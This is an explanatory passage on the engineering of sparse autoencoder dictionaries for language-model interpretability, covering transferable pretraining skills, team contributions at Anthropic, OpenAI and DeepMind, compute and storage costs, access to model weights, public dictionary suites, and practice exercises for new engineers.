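Dictionary training takes several of the same skills as pretraining, the long first stage of building a language model. Each skill comes with habits that can mislead an engineer who is new to dictionaries.

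| Pretraining skill | Use in dictionary training | Where experience misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting a model across accelerators | Tensor sharding carries over almost unchanged | Pipeline parallelism and fully sharded data parallelism need many layers |
| Writing kernels | Sparse kernels cut the arithmetic by up to six times | High utilisation can mean that the chips are mostly multiplying by zero |
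| Supplying data | Trainers need fast disks and well-mixed batches | An activation can take up thousands of times as much space as a token |
| Fitting scaling laws | Small runs predict good widths, run lengths and learning rates | The lowest loss may not give the most useful latents |
| Diagnosing unstable runs | Gradient clipping and a smaller Adam ϵ both help | The loss can fall smoothly while most latents die |

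Scaling laws are probably where old habits do the most damage. In pretraining, a change that lowers the loss is usually worth keeping. Templeton and colleagues tried a sparsity penalty based on the tanh function, and their proxy metrics improved. The latents became less interpretable, though, and the team couldn't explain why. An engineer who looked only at the metrics would have kept the change. (Anthropic did adopt a tanh penalty in 2025, but as part of its new JumpReLU recipe.)

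A dictionary project also runs many shorter jobs that depend on each other, whereas pretraining centres on one very long job. For example, the activations have to be ready before the shuffle can start, and the shuffle has to finish before training. Anthropic built a program to launch such jobs automatically, with a web page to track them. It also had to rebuild its visualisation tools to handle millions of latents, a problem that pretraining engineers rarely face.

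Tom Conerly at Anthropic argued for borrowing a habit from ordinary software engineering and regularly training a standard set of baseline dictionaries. The baselines gave every experiment a point of comparison and showed when a code change had accidentally made training worse. Catching such mistakes matters more for dictionaries than for language models because a bug can lower a dictionary's quality without obviously affecting the loss.

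### Who did the work

The papers from all three companies state what each author contributed. The table gives the people named for the main engineering tasks.

| Task | Anthropic, Claude 3 Sonnet | OpenAI, GPT-4 | DeepMind, Gemma Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code and sharding | Adly Templeton | Leo Gao | Tom Lieberum, Vikrant Varma |
| Collecting, shuffling and loading activations | Templeton, Tom Conerly, Jonathan Marcus | Henk Tillman, Gao | Lieberum, Varma, Lewis Smith |
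| Training experiments | Conerly, Templeton, Trenton Bricken, Marcus | Gao, Tom Dupré la Tour | Senthooran Rajamanoharan |

Each team relied on only a few people for the engineering. Anthropic's paper has 26 authors, but three of them built most of the training infrastructure. At OpenAI, Gao wrote the training code, the kernels and the parallelism, and ran most of the scaling experiments.

These teams had a lot of help with infrastructure and code. Templeton and colleagues thank Anthropic's Systems team for supporting the cluster. DeepMind's training code relied on an older interpretability codebase, written largely by János Kramár. He also wrote Mishax, a library that adapted the code to the newest Gemma models, and DeepMind released it publicly.

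Several authors had worked on pretraining before. Tom Henighan, who led Anthropic's project, co-wrote OpenAI's original 2020 paper on scaling laws for language models and was first author of a follow-up that year. Alec Radford and Jeffrey Wu, both on the OpenAI team, co-wrote the GPT-2 paper and the original scaling-laws paper. Gao was first author of *The Pile* (2020), which describes an 800-gigabyte collection of text for training language models.

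Their experience shows in the work. Radford suggested adding an irreducible term to OpenAI's scaling law, and Gao and colleagues cite Henighan's follow-up paper as precedent for such terms. Henighan also worked on Anthropic's scaling-law experiments for dictionaries.

This fits the claim that large-model engineers put their laboratories ahead, but it isn't strong evidence. Someone without a pretraining background might also have succeeded at the tasks that a contribution statement credits to these engineers. The companies with the best engineers also had the most compute, so it is hard to tell which of the two put them ahead.

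Some of the expertise also came from outside the large companies. *The Pile* was a project of the non-profit EleutherAI. Hoagy Cunningham was the first author of one of the two 2023 papers that popularised sparse autoencoders for language models, and wrote it outside the large laboratories. Cunningham then joined Anthropic and tested whether the method would work on Sonnet's residual stream. The companies therefore gained part of their lead in skill by hiring.

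### How much skill explains

Engineering skill matters because mistakes can waste most of a compute budget. Gao and colleagues found that a naive implementation could be ten times slower than theirs at the largest scale, and that up to 90% of latents could die without measures to prevent it. If both happened in the same run, each working latent would take about 90 times as much compute time as in a fast run with 7% dead latents.

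Skill probably mattered most in 2024, when nobody had published a full recipe for training at this scale. Most of the underlying ideas were already public. TopK dates from 2013, and ProLU, a rival rule that OpenAI tested, came from a post on the Alignment Forum. The difficult part of much of the 2024 work was arguably getting existing techniques to work at a larger scale.

Small experiments were also cheap. For one of OpenAI's baselines on GPT-2 small, each run made eight passes over 6.4 billion tokens. With 32,768 latents, a run would cost about $27 at the accelerator price used earlier, and all 20 combinations of learning rate and L1 penalty would cost about $540. Many outside groups could have afforded that, so lack of money didn't stop them from working out a good recipe on small models.

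The recipes spread quickly once they were public. *Llama Scope* appeared in October 2024, four months after OpenAI's paper, and combined ideas from all three companies. It used OpenAI's TopK but ranked latents by their value times the length of their decoder column, an idea from Anthropic. After training, it replaced TopK with a fixed threshold, which makes the dictionary work like DeepMind's JumpReLU.

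The researchers also made a change of their own, because some latents weren't active until halfway through training. They started with as many active latents as the activation has dimensions, then lowered the number to k over the first 10% of the run. After that, dead latents were rarely a problem, even without an auxiliary loss.

Ideas also spread between the large companies. For Gemma Scope 2, Callum McDougall and colleagues at DeepMind used what they call "a variant of Leo Gao's sparse kernels", because adapting a published design was easier than inventing one. McDougall also brought knowledge from Anthropic's Sonnet project, to which he had contributed before leading Gemma Scope 2.

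McDougall did most of the work on Gemma Scope 2, starting from the code Lieberum and Varma designed for the first suite. Since one person could do so much of it, the hardest engineering problems have probably been solved already, at least for a team that has the code.

Following a published recipe doesn't guarantee that every run will succeed, though. He and colleagues followed DeepMind's in most respects, but used a learning rate almost three times as high and batches five times as large, with the same settings for every dictionary. On Qwen3-1.7B, the wider dictionaries for attention outputs preserved the model's performance less consistently than the narrow ones. At one early layer, they also explained unusually little of the variance.

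He and colleagues suggest that the extra latents split stable features into less consistent pieces. Poorly suited settings could also be the cause, since the best learning rate usually falls as a dictionary widens. A few more runs could tell these explanations apart, but choosing those runs takes skill that a team can't get from downloads alone.

### What compute and storage explain

Lieberum and colleagues say that the high cost of training a comprehensive suite of sparse autoencoders limits research outside industry. Gemma Scope took about 6.3 × 10^22 operations, more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3. DeepMind used that compute to train more than 2,000 dictionaries, counting versions with different levels of sparsity. The running example uses almost the same amount to train a single dictionary of 16.8 million latents.

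At the earlier price, that much compute costs about $110,000. The storage could easily cost more. At $20 per terabyte per month, storing the 20 PiB of activations for Gemma Scope would cost $450,000 a month, and the 110 petabytes for Gemma Scope 2 would cost $2.2 million a month. DeepMind's own disks were surely much cheaper, but few outside groups could store that much data even at a lower price. A single wide dictionary needs far less storage.

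A university can afford to train a moderately sized suite of dictionaries. Training all 256 dictionaries in Llama Scope would take about 10^21 operations and cost about $1,800 per billion training tokens. Running the 8-billion-parameter language model adds little to this if the dictionaries share its forward passes.

On a small cluster like He and colleagues' 14 GPUs, the limit is training time rather than memory. Their dictionaries for Qwen3-1.7B have up to about 65,000 latents. Each needs only about 4 GB for weights, gradients and Adam state, so every GPU could train a different one without sharding. The set for this model has 336 dictionaries, covering 28 layers, three sites, two widths and two levels of sparsity. If each trained on all 9 billion tokens and the GPUs ran at 40% of peak speed, the whole set would take about six weeks.

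The running example would take about two and a half years on the same GPUs with dense training, or about five months with ideal sparse kernels. It would also need more than twice their total memory of about 2 TB. The team ran short of compute at a much smaller scale. It has so far released dictionaries for only nine of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, and only for the residual stream.

In Alibaba's other project, Qwen-Scope, the Qwen team covered seven models and trained on the company's own pretraining data. He and colleagues worked at the same company on the same family of models, but used 14 GPUs and public text. The projects had different aims, so this isn't a clean test, but it suggests that even at a company that builds large models, it matters how much of the company's compute and data a team can use.

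Cost also only partly explains why none of the open-weight models in the table has a dictionary as wide as the running example's. With the published kernels, the running example might need only $19,000 of compute, and 128 accelerators could in theory finish it in two and a half days. Failed runs and tuning would make a real project cost several times as much, but a well-funded university could still pay for it. The weak evidence that extra width is useful may discourage people as much as the price does.

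### What access explains

Outsiders can't train a dictionary on Claude or GPT-4, whatever their budget or engineering skill, because they don't have access to the weights. That is enough to explain why Anthropic and OpenAI were the first to produce the best-known results of 2024, and why nobody outside has repeated them.

Both companies shared their results selectively. Templeton and colleagues withheld Sonnet's size and left the units off some plots, for safety and competitive reasons. OpenAI released its code and a full set of dictionaries for GPT-2 small, but only a viewer for GPT-4. Outsiders can see examples of what activates a GPT-4 latent, but they can't run the dictionary on new text or check the reported error.

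Access to the training text matters too, though less. DeepMind trained its Gemma Scope dictionaries on text from the same distribution as Gemma's pretraining data. He and colleagues used FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, which makes their work easier to reproduce. But a dictionary learns most about the kinds of text most common in its training data. When Lieberum and colleagues compared several kinds of text, Gemma Scope did worst on a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings, probably because it was trained mostly on English. A dictionary trained only on educational pages could also do poorly on casual conversation or code.

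Access is much less of an obstacle with open models. Anyone can download Llama or Qwen, and Goodfire collected billions of activations from a trillion-parameter model. The remaining obstacles are money, skill and motivation.

Access seems to be the main explanation for the results on closed models. For open models, compute and storage matter most today. Skill gave the companies a head start in 2024, but much of what they knew was public within months. They could regain that lead if they develop much better methods and keep them private.

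### What public dictionaries and code changed

Before 2024, a researcher who wanted a good dictionary for a modern language model usually had to train one. Public suites of dictionaries now exist for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Many of the experiments described earlier used them, including tests of feature manifolds, massive activations and neurons.

These suites are useful beyond the data they were trained on. *Llama Scope* trained its dictionaries on the base model, then tested them on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Reconstruction with the wider dictionary at layer 15 raised the base model's loss by 0.162 and the chat model's by only 0.090. The smaller increase may only mean that chat data is less sensitive to errors, but the dictionary clearly still worked. The dictionaries for nearly all the other layers also transferred well, except the one for the last layer.

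The same dictionaries worked fairly well on long documents. They were trained on texts of 1,024 tokens, and near the end of 8,192-token documents their error was 12% higher than on the training data. The average number of active latents rose from 50 to 55. A researcher can therefore often start with an existing dictionary and fine-tune it only if the errors matter.

Teams that still need to train their own autoencoders can use public code. OpenAI's release includes its kernels, and the Llama Scope team published its tools for training, interpretation and visualisation. Other options are the dictionary_learning library, by Marks, Karvonen and Mueller, and the libraries for cross-layer transcoders described earlier. Teams can also use Neuronpedia, which hosts interactive pages for Gemma Scope, instead of building their own viewer.

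This has made it easier for newcomers to start. A student can study a million latents in Gemma without renting a cluster, and a group with a dozen GPUs can cover a small model thoroughly. But outsiders still can't examine the internals of closed models or reproduce results about them. And if the public dictionaries use the wrong layer, sparsity or training text for a researcher's question, the researcher still has to train a new one.

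### What to be able to do first

A group should first check whether it needs to train its own sparse autoencoders. If a public suite already covers its language model, its first hire should be good at testing latents rather than training autoencoders. Testing a latent means checking what activates it weakly as well as strongly, changing its value to see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected, and comparing it with a linear probe.

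If the group does have to train, the number of latents it needs determines whom to hire. With 8,192-dimensional activations, a single 80 GB accelerator can hold the weights, gradients and Adam state for at most about 300,000 latents, and somewhat fewer because the data also needs memory. A dictionary that fits on one accelerator doesn't need to be sharded. Running a large subject model usually takes more compute than training such a dictionary, so the most useful engineer is one who can collect and store activations efficiently. Experts in sharding and kernels become essential at millions of latents.

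An engineer who is new to this work can practise on GPT-2 small, where mistakes are cheap and OpenAI's released dictionaries provide something to compare against. Four exercises cover most of what matters:

1. Estimate the memory, arithmetic and disk speed for a run on paper, then measure all three. A large difference usually points to a bug or a misunderstanding.
2. Train a TopK dictionary with the same width and k as a released one, and compare the error and the share of dead latents.
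3. Split the dictionary across two accelerators and check that the first few updates match those from a single accelerator. The final latents are a poor test, because tiny numerical differences can change many of them.
4. Train a very wide dictionary without the auxiliary loss or the transposed start, and work out what went wrong from the logs alone.

The last exercise is probably the most valuable for someone from pretraining. The loss will keep falling, so the engineer has to spot the problem in the histogram of how often each latent is active. They should then read the text that activates fifty randomly chosen latents from a healthy run. This takes an afternoon and is the quickest way to learn how much the loss doesn't measure.
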